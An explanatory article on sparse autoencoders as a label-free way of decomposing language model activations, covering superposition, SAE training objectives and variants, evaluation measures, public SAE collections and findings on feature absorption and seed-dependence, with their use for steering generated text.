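# Sparse autoencoders as a label-free decomposition of language model activations, and their use for steering text

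## Model activations, directions and superposition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large set that the SAE has learned. Researchers train it on that activity alone, without labels such as "baseball", "angry" or "Korean". Many of the learned directions still match something a person can name, and adding more of one while the model writes can push the text towards that thing. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. It relies on assumptions about how language models hold information, some of which are well supported and some still conjecture.

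### From text to activation vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks the most likely token or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Changing the next-token probabilities can therefore change the generated text.

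Most language models today are transformers, and interpretability researchers mostly describe them in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on each token separately. Both parts take the list as input, compute something from it and add the result back to it. The residual stream is this running total, the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

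The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an activation vector. In the residual stream, it may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. An activation vector reflects only the text up to and including its own token, because information flows only forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the word "bar", which can mean a place that serves drinks or a piece of metal. When a sentence opens with "The bar", the activation vector at "bar" cannot reflect which meaning is intended, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later.

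The layers also have to share the residual stream's limited dimensions when they pass information to one another. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have therefore already written to the stream, and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it.

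### Concepts as directions

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The headline is about tennis, names two players, and reports a lopsided championship match in England. A single vector that represents the headline well should encode all of this.

The linear representation hypothesis proposes a simple way in which it could. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the vector for a text is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present:

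x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here x is the activation vector, a₁ to aₘ are the directions of m concepts, and z₁ to zₘ are their strengths. For any given text, nearly all the strengths are zero, because most concepts have nothing to do with it.

The idea owes much to early word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested that a single direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on one test of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one, so it is unclear how far the result generalises. The survey also describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear readout of its activations could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, which looked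 like evidence against the hypothesis. When the researchers had the readout classify stones as "my stone" or "your stone" instead, its accuracy reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by colour.

The hypothesis that every concept has a direction is probably false. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Many cases support the weaker claim that some concepts have directions, including sentiment and the latitude and longitude of places. But Lee and colleagues object that this claim is so loose that it is hard to refute, and that finding a direction for one concept in one model does not guarantee the same for other concepts or models. The objection seems right. The weaker claim is enough to start working with SAEs, but it leaves open which concepts a method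 based on directions will miss.

### Why single neurons were judged poor units

If concepts are directions, it would be convenient for each neuron to represent one concept, since a neuron also defines a direction, the axis along which only that neuron's output varies. There is some reason to expect this in an MLP, because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. The residual stream has no such axes, because rotating it, and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

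Even in MLPs, a neuron often doesn't correspond to a single concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined a small language model with 512 MLP neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. We can infer little about the text from the activity of such a polysemantic neuron, and there is no obvious reason why increasing its activation should produce more Korean without affecting citations. This problem led researchers to look for other units, although Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, have recently challenged the view that neurons are poor units.

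The leading explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another. With more than n, some directions must overlap, and they cannot all line up with neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial inputs of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover all five, varying only how often the inputs were active. When the inputs were usually active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the inputs in each pair pointing in opposite directions.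 At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The training objective balances the gain from representing another input against the interference from overlap, and rarely active inputs seldom interfere.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, even though the directions are still at right angles. Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To see why, suppose there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the network gets A right and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it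 fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a real language model. Superposition is best treated as a working hypothesis, though researchers have observed its mechanism in toy networks.

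### Three concepts in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case of superposition represents three concepts in a plane, which has only two dimensions. Three arrows of length 1 start from the same point, 120 degrees apart, and stand for baseball, anger and French. The toy networks did learn this layout. The sum of the arrows for a text's concepts represents the text. Reading a concept back means taking the dot product of that sum with the concept's arrow and setting any negative result to zero, as the common neural-network function ReLU does. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others −0.5.

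| Active concepts | Dot products (baseball, anger, French) | After dropping negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Baseball and anger | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is active, the recovery is exact at any strength, because all the interference is negative and the last step removes it. When two are active at strength 1, the readout picks out the right pair but gives each a value of only 0.5, because each loses 0.5 to interference from the other. If the strengths are unequal, the weaker concept can be lost. With baseball at 1 and anger at 0.4, baseball reads 0.8, but anger comes to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the last step sets to zero. When all three concepts are active at equal strength, their arrows sum to zero, the same result as for a text that contains none of them.

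In the two-concept cases the information is still there, because every point of the plane corresponds to exactly one combination of at most two of these concepts. A better procedure than dot products could recover that combination. In the last row the information is lost and, as Shi and colleagues observe, no decoder can distinguish the full text from the empty one.

So recovery depends on few concepts being active at once, a condition known as sparsity. If each of the three concepts appears independently in 1% of texts, the simple readout is exact for about 99% of the texts that contain at least one of them.

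Larger spaces have room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, with overlaps much smaller than 0.5. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed that if at most k of m concepts are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read every concept with a plain dot product, to within a fixed error. They also proved that this number cannot be reduced by much. Because it grows with the logarithm of m, squaring the total number of concepts only doubles the dimensions needed, while doubling the number active at once quadruples them. The theorem shows that a space can hold this many concepts, but not that trained models store them this way.

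Their analysis also distinguishes the direction along which a model writes a concept from the best direction for detecting it, a distinction missing from the triangle example. The two can differ because a good detector has to be nearly at right angles to the directions along which the model writes other concepts, and that can mean tilting it away from the concept's own direction.

In the triangle example, the directions are known. In a trained model, a researcher sees only the sums and must use many of them to infer both the directions and how strongly each contributes. Sparsity makes this possible. Peng and colleagues proved that if activation vectors are sparse sums of this kind, and the concepts occur in enough different combinations, then the set of directions is essentially unique. Any smaller set that describes the vectors exactly must combine at least twice as many directions for some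 texts. Whether real activation vectors meet these conditions is an empirical question.

### Steering, with labels and without

Directions can be used to change a model's activations as well as to interpret them. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, so that its text moves towards or away from a concept. The simplest method adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector at a chosen layer, and the remaining layers then compute from the altered vector. The size of the change is the steering strength. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) adds the condition that the text should stay coherent, so the aim is the smallest change that brings the concept in. Text that only repeats the word "baseball", for example, would not meet this condition. Prompting can also introduce a concept, for instance by asking for a poem about baseball. It changes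 the model's input instead of editing its activations directly, and it is a demanding baseline for steering.

Steering requires a direction, which usually comes from examples labelled by whether they contain a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen, for instance, use posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users have tagged with words such as "baseball". The simplest form of supervised steering averages the activation vectors of the examples that contain the concept, subtracts the average of those that don't, and uses the difference as the direction. This gives one direction per concept, but someone must list the concepts in advance and find examples of each, so the method misses any concept that nobody thought to list. The difference between the averages also includes anything else that distinguishes the two sets of text, such as the fact that posts about baseball are usually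 American.

An SAE learns a set of directions without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. It trains on a very large number of activation vectors from ordinary text, eight billion in the case of Bricken and colleagues, and learns to rebuild each vector using only a few of the directions. The set may include concepts that no one would have listed, and closely related concepts may get separate directions, so researchers hope for finer control. The set may also lack the concept a user wants, and the directions come without names. Researchers call each learned unit a feature. Many also use the word for a concept the model is supposed to have stored, but a learned feature may match such a concept well, badly or not at all.

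An SAE will decompose even vectors that the model did not build from sparse directions, so the first question about the method is whether its label-free decomposition finds concepts that people can use. If it does, the second question is whether its features steer a model better, or more finely, than directions made from labelled examples.

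## How a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels

Training an SAE requires a trained language model, whose weights stay fixed, and a large amount of ordinary text. Researchers run the model on the text and save the activation vectors at one layer, one for each token. This can take a lot of storage. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. Researchers then multiply all the vectors by a fixed number so that their average squared length is 1. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude from layer to layer, and that the same training settings carry over more reliably after rescaling.

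Training then repeats the same steps for each small batch of vectors. The encoder turns each vector into a list of feature activations, most of them zero, and the decoder turns each list back into a vector. The loss is a single number that combines how far the rebuilt vectors are from the originals with how active the features were. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the SAE's weights would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. At 4,096 vectors per batch, the size McDougall and colleagues use, eight billion vectors give about two million updates.

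### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation vector with n entries, and let the SAE have m features, with m much larger than n. The original design is

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc is the encoder direction of one feature. The encoder takes its dot product with x and adds a learned constant, the feature's bias. This gives the feature's pre-activation, and ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. The result, f, is the list of feature activations. Each column of W_dec is a decoder direction, d, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to the activations:

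x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b_dec

Apart from the constant vector b_dec, this is the same sum as in the linear representation hypothesis, with learned directions in place of the ones the model supposedly uses. The network is shallow but large. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) is a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each SAE has 65,536 features, 16 for each of the 4,096 entries in the activation vector. Its encoder and decoder together have about 537 million weights, and each of the model's 36 layers needs its own SAE.

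The loss for one vector is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ, which sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, an SAE with 2n features could reconstruct every vector exactly by giving each axis one feature for positive values and another for negative ones. That would only copy the vector's entries into a new list. The penalty raises the loss when many features are active at once, so training favors directions that can be combined a few at a time to reconstruct a vector.

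Training an SAE requires no labels, because the reconstruction target is the input x itself and the loss contains only x and numbers that the SAE computes from x. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in activation vectors, and researchers normally train one on labelled examples.

People still choose the text, the layer, the number of features and the penalty on feature activity. The text probably matters a good deal, since an SAE trained only on code is unlikely to learn a feature for baseball. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on web pages filtered for educational content. The SAEs in *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, uploaded by one person, were trained only on programming text.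 For chat models, McDougall and colleagues start from SAEs trained on general text and continue training them on the models' replies to users.

### What the loss favors in the three-direction example

The triangle of baseball, anger and French illustrates the effect of this loss. If the three arrows are both the encoder and decoder directions, and all biases are zero, then the baseball feature has an activation of 1 for a text about baseball alone at strength 1. The decoder returns the baseball arrow, so the error is zero.

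For a text with baseball and anger, both at strength 1, x is the sum of their two arrows and also has length 1. The encoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The decoder adds half of each arrow, which rebuilds half of x. The missing half has length 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25.

Making the encoder directions longer during training would reduce this error only slightly. Multiplying them by s gives an error of (1 − s/2)² on texts with two concepts and (1 − s)² on texts with one. At s = 2, the first error is 0 but the second is 1. If one text in ten has two concepts and the rest have one, the average error is lowest at s ≈ 1.03, where it is 0.024, compared with 0.025 at s = 1. Texts with two concepts are still rebuilt badly because they are too rare to have much effect on the average.

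If baseball and anger are the only two concepts that ever occur together, we can add a fourth feature in the direction of the sum of their arrows, which points directly away from the French arrow. We also double all the encoder directions and set every encoder bias to −1. On a text about baseball alone, the baseball feature's activation is then 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 and the fourth feature's is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. On an angry text about baseball, the fourth feature has activation 1 and the baseball and anger features both have activation 0. The reconstruction is now perfect in every case, the L1 penalty is no higher, and only one feature is active at a time.

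So the loss is lower, but the dictionary is arguably worse, because the baseball feature is now off for an angry text about baseball. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs learn such combined features in toy models, and they list whether this also happens in real models as an open problem. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the features match the concepts the language model itself uses.

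### Unit length and shrinkage

Training can reduce a plain L1 penalty without making the activations any sparser. If it halves every feature activation and doubles the length of every decoder direction, the reconstruction and the number of active features stay the same, but the penalty halves. Repeating this could make the penalty arbitrarily small. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to hold every decoder direction to length 1. McDougall and colleagues, for example, rescale the directions after every update. Unit length also makes activations easy to read, since a feature with activation 3 contributes a vector of length 3. An alternative is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction inside the penalty, which solves the problem without fixing the lengths.

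The penalty's other fault is harder to remove. Take a vector that contains a single feature's direction at strength a, and let h be the activation the encoder gives that feature. Because the direction has length 1, the loss is

(a − h)² + λh

The slope of the loss with respect to h is −2(a − h) + λ, which is zero when h = a − λ/2. If a concept's strength a is 2 and λ = 0.4, the best activation is 1.8. It gives a loss of 0.76, while the correct value of 2 gives 0.80. With this λ, the penalty sets the activation to zero for any concept with a strength of 0.2 or less, which produces sparsity, but it also lowers stronger activations by 0.2. Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage.

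In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured shrinkage in trained SAEs by keeping the decoder and the choice of active features fixed and searching for the activation values that best reconstructed each vector. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, these values were on average higher than the encoder's, as the derivation predicts. Using them improved the reconstruction but closed only part of the gap to a newer design, so these SAEs must also have been choosing worse sets of features.

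A fixed penalty for each active feature, however strongly it activates, would avoid shrinkage. In the example above, the loss would be (a − h)² + λ with the feature on and a² with it off. The best activation when the feature is on is exactly a, and turning it on lowers the loss if a² exceeds λ (a above about 0.63 for λ = 0.4). But a small change to a weight usually leaves the number of active features the same, so the penalty usually gives gradient descent no information about which way to adjust the weight. Several designs from 2024 address this problem in different ways.

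### Separating which features are on from how strongly

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced Gated SAEs, which split the encoder's work in two. One set of pre-activations, the gate, determines whether each feature is on, and another set determines how large its activation is. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the activations. The on-off step gives no training signal, so the loss has a further term for the error in reconstructing the vector from the gate's values through a frozen copy of the decoder. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the full formula. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as the original design for a comparable reconstruction.

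TopK SAEs drop the penalty, so the loss is just the squared error. Instead, the encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues, who applied this older idea to language models at scale, point out that it removes shrinkage and lets researchers set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Its weakness is that k is the same for every token, which Gao and colleagues themselves thought was probably not ideal. In the triangle, k = 1 suits a text about baseball alone, but on an angry text about baseball it would drop one of the two concepts.

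*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead of to each vector. With 4,096 vectors and k = 50, the encoder keeps the 204,800 largest activations in the batch, so a complex token can have 90 active features and a simple one 15. If the encoder still used this rule after training, one text's features would depend on the other texts in its batch. Trained BatchTopK SAEs therefore use a single fixed threshold for all features, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

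JumpReLU SAEs use a threshold from the start, and learn a separate one for each feature. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) motivates this with a feature whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present, and low but not always negative when it is absent. Suppose the pre-activation is 2 when the concept is present and at most 0.3 when it is absent. With ReLU, the feature often activates when the concept is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.3 prevents this but also reduces the 2 to 1.7. A threshold of 0.3 prevents it and leaves the 2 unchanged.

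The penalty in this design is λ times the number of active features, the fixed amount per feature described above. The thresholds are trained using averages over many tokens. For most tokens, raising a threshold slightly changes nothing. For the few whose pre-activation is right at the threshold, the feature turns off, which makes the reconstruction a little worse and lowers the count by one. The training program estimates both effects from tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold, then adjusts the threshold accordingly. McDougall and colleagues instead used a penalty that grows as the count departs from a chosen target, which lets researchers set the level of sparsity much as they would with TopK.

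It is unclear which design is best. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that TopK gave the best overall balance of sparsity and reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested SAEs with about 131,000 features on three layers of the model Gemma 2 9B and found JumpReLU better than Gated and as good as TopK or slightly better. Each group favored its own method, though the DeepMind group called its advantage mild. Five people also gave 405 ratings of features from the Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, judging whether each feature responded to mostly one thing. The three designs scored about the same. The newer designs made reconstructions more accurate, but nobody could show that any of them produced features that were easier to understand.

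JumpReLU and TopK also produce more features that are active on over 10% of tokens, and these tend to be hard to interpret. These features never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, about 80 of 131,000. McDougall and colleagues later eliminated them by adding a penalty on features that activate too often.

### Nested dictionaries

Larger dictionaries bring a different problem. As the number of features grows, broad features tend to break up into narrow ones or to lose some of their cases to them, faults that researchers call feature splitting and feature absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, address this by changing the loss. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the dictionary contains a series of smaller ones, each made up of the first so many features of the whole, and every one of them has to rebuild the vector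 by itself:

L = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ features)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ features)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all m features)‖²

Suppose the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. All three terms use the first 1,000 features, and the first term uses only those. A feature for sport in general lowers the error on far more texts than a feature for tie-breaks at Wimbledon, so training favors putting the broad feature early and the narrow one later. Training an ordinary SAE with 16,000 features creates no such pressure to keep a general sport feature if narrower features can together cover the same texts.

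This change affects the loss, so it can be combined with the others. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses it with BatchTopK, and McDougall and colleagues use it with JumpReLU. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs perform best or nearly best on several tests, including removing a chosen concept, and their performance holds steady or improves as the dictionary grows. However, the nested loss does not guarantee that a second training run will find the same useful features.

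### Features that never activate

Many features can end up dead, meaning that they never activate. If a feature's pre-activation is negative on every token, its activation is always zero and the decoder never uses its direction. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the loss, so training doesn't update them, and the feature usually stays dead. Dead features waste computing power and make the reconstruction worse. Gao and colleagues, who count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no countermeasures. They also report that an SAE trained by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024 had only 12 million live features out of 34 million.

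Bricken and colleagues had dealt with the problem by periodically resetting dead features to new starting values. Gao and colleagues made two changes that prevent most dead features. They started each feature with identical encoder and decoder directions, so that it initially detects the same direction it writes. They also added a loss term that trains a selection of the dead features to rebuild whatever the live features missed, which gives the dead ones a training signal again. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) gives typical settings of 512 dead features at a time and a weight of 1/32 for the extra term. With both changes, only 7% of the features in a 16-million-feature SAE were dead. The Qwen Team used the same weight and ended with almost no dead features.

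*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found that BatchTopK SAEs, and to a greater extent Matryoshka SAEs, still had dead features despite the extra term when only about 15 features were active at a time. Most of these features did activate occasionally, but far too rarely to pass the 10-million-token test. The test can't distinguish a useless feature from a very specialised one, since a feature for a concept that comes up once in 50 million tokens would usually fail it too.

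### How to measure a trained SAE

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per token. There is no agreed best L0. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs with L0 values from about 50 to 820, while some SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have an L0 of 10.

Researchers usually measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the SAE's average squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation vector. In the triangle, if every text contained two concepts and each pair was equally common, the average vector would be zero, and predicting it would give an error of 1. The SAE's error is 0.25, so it would explain 75% of the variance, even though it gives each concept half its true strength.

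Variance explained counts all errors of the same size equally, but a small error in a direction that later layers rely on can harm the language model's predictions more than a large error elsewhere. Researchers therefore also replace the original activation vector with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's loss on next-token prediction rises. This rise is often called delta loss. He et al. found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on variance explained but generally reduced delta loss.

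Delta loss needs a scale, and the choice of scale can make an SAE look better than it is. One common method compares the damage with that caused by setting every entry of the activation vector to zero. By that standard, the 16-million-feature SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the computing power needed to train a language model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place. That was 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The reconstruction error evidently contains a good deal of information that the model uses but the dictionary has no features for.

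A perfect score on all these measures would not show that an SAE is useful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time. It could assign a separate feature to every activation vector and rebuild them all exactly, with the lowest possible L0, but we would learn nothing about how the vectors are related. McDougall and colleagues say there is still no consensus on how to measure SAE quality reliably. These measures are most useful for comparing SAEs of the same size on the same layer.

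### From small models to public collections

The approach goes back to 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed learning a dictionary from unlabelled data. *Position* (2025) describes early SAEs that took images as input and learned features such as edges. The first well-known results on language models came in 2023 and used very small models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small models from the open Pythia family, and Bricken and colleagues studied a model with only one layer. Both groups trained their SAEs with ReLU and the L1 penalty.

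Within a year, companies were training SAEs on the far larger models behind their chatbots. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature from the same project was used in a widely publicised demonstration in which Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The GPT-4 SAE, trained on 40 billion tokens, followed that June. Gao and colleagues found that the error fell in a regular way as they added features and computing power, but that larger language models needed more features to reach the same error. The amount of training text required grew more slowly than the number of features, and on GPT-4, ten times as many features needed roughly 4.5 times as many tokens.

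Few researchers outside these companies could afford such training, which is why public collections have mattered so much. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B version, hundreds of SAEs in all, by Google DeepMind's count. A good deal of the later work on steering uses them. Newer collections cover newer models:

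| Collection | Language models | Features per SAE | L0 | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, all layers | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU, Matryoshka |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B, all layers | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (June 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, all layers; 8B, early layers | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 | JumpReLU |
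| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | Qwen3.8 27B, all 64 layers, code only | 40,960 | 50 | TopK |

The million-feature SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 exist only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. In June 2026, He and colleagues promised to release within months the weights of Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a collection they trained on 14 graphics processors. The interpretability company Goodfire has released SAEs for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, also lists SAEs for the open models Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a Matryoshka SAE with about 131,000 features for one layer of Gemma 4 31B.

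In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their team has given lower priority to basic research on tools like SAEs. They are less excited about new designs than about real uses, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely. They also suggest comparing SAE features with ordinary steering vectors and testing whether SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks.

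## What the learned features capture and how stable they are

There are two ways to interpret an SAE's dictionary. The ambitious interpretation is that it is an inventory of the model's own units, and that better training brings it closer to the one correct list. The modest interpretation is that it is one of many useful ways to divide the same activations. Steering could work under either interpretation, because adding a direction to the activations may make the model write about baseball even if it has no single unit for baseball. If the dictionary lacks a concept, the gap is evidence about the model under the ambitious interpretation, but under the modest one it may reflect only the size chosen for the SAE.

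### Features compared with neurons

The best-known evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons comes from Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model. Their SAE decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists separate features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. One of the researchers then rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater read passages that activated each one, grouped by activation strength from weak to strong, and scored how specific and consistent an explanation they supported, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

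That gap is very large, and the blinding rules out plain favoritism. But the comparison used one rater and one very small model, and the rating measures only whether the passages on which a feature is active have anything in common. It doesn't show which similar passages the feature missed, whether another SAE would contain the feature, or whether the language model uses it.

### Splitting and absorption

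Feature splitting can turn a broad feature for mathematics into separate features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature splitting with an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, they found one feature for tokens beginning with a capital L and another for tokens beginning with a lowercase l.

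The researchers measured splitting by training a classifier on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1. This score combines the share of flagged tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that are flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Where a letter had split, the additional feature typically raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. This kind of splitting does little harm, because anyone who wants all the words with L can use both features.

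Absorption is worse, because the broad feature still looks intact while narrower features activate in its place on some inputs. Pressure towards sparsity is enough to cause this. In a simple example, the direction s represents "starts with S", the direction t represents the word "short", and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. The token "sun" has the vector s, and "short" has the vector s + t because it also starts with S. A natural dictionary has the decoder directions s and t. It reconstructs "short" from two features, each with an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ.

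If the encoder direction of the "starts with S" feature changes to s − t and its decoder direction stays the same, its activation is still 1 on "sun" but 0 on "short". If the "short" feature has decoder direction (s + t)/√2 and encoder direction √2 t, its activation is 0 on "sun" and √2 on "short". The SAE still reconstructs both tokens exactly, but "short" now needs only one active feature, and its penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Unlike the combined feature for baseball and anger, absorption needs no extra dictionary entry, because "short" never occurs without its first letter.

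Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial vectors made from four known directions. An SAE with four features recovered all four directions when they occurred independently. When one direction occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the arrangement just described.

The researchers then found the same effect in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One feature at layer 3 detects tokens that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on "short", where a feature for that word activates instead. Compared with the S feature, the "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar to that of a linear probe for S, but its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers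 first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction.

They counted such cases conservatively. A case counted only if all the features for a letter were off on a token that the probe classified correctly, and a single other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. No SAE detected first letters as well as the probe did.

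The consequences may be milder for steering than for detection. In the worked example, the broad feature's decoder direction is still exactly s, so it would push text towards words that start with S just as effectively as before. The narrow feature is more of a concern, because strengthening "short" would also unintentionally add some of "starts with S".

### What changes with the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in the seed. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the activations of one MLP layer in a small Pythia model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity.

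Paulo and Belrose compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. This standard is not strict, since two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. Only 42% of the features met it. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

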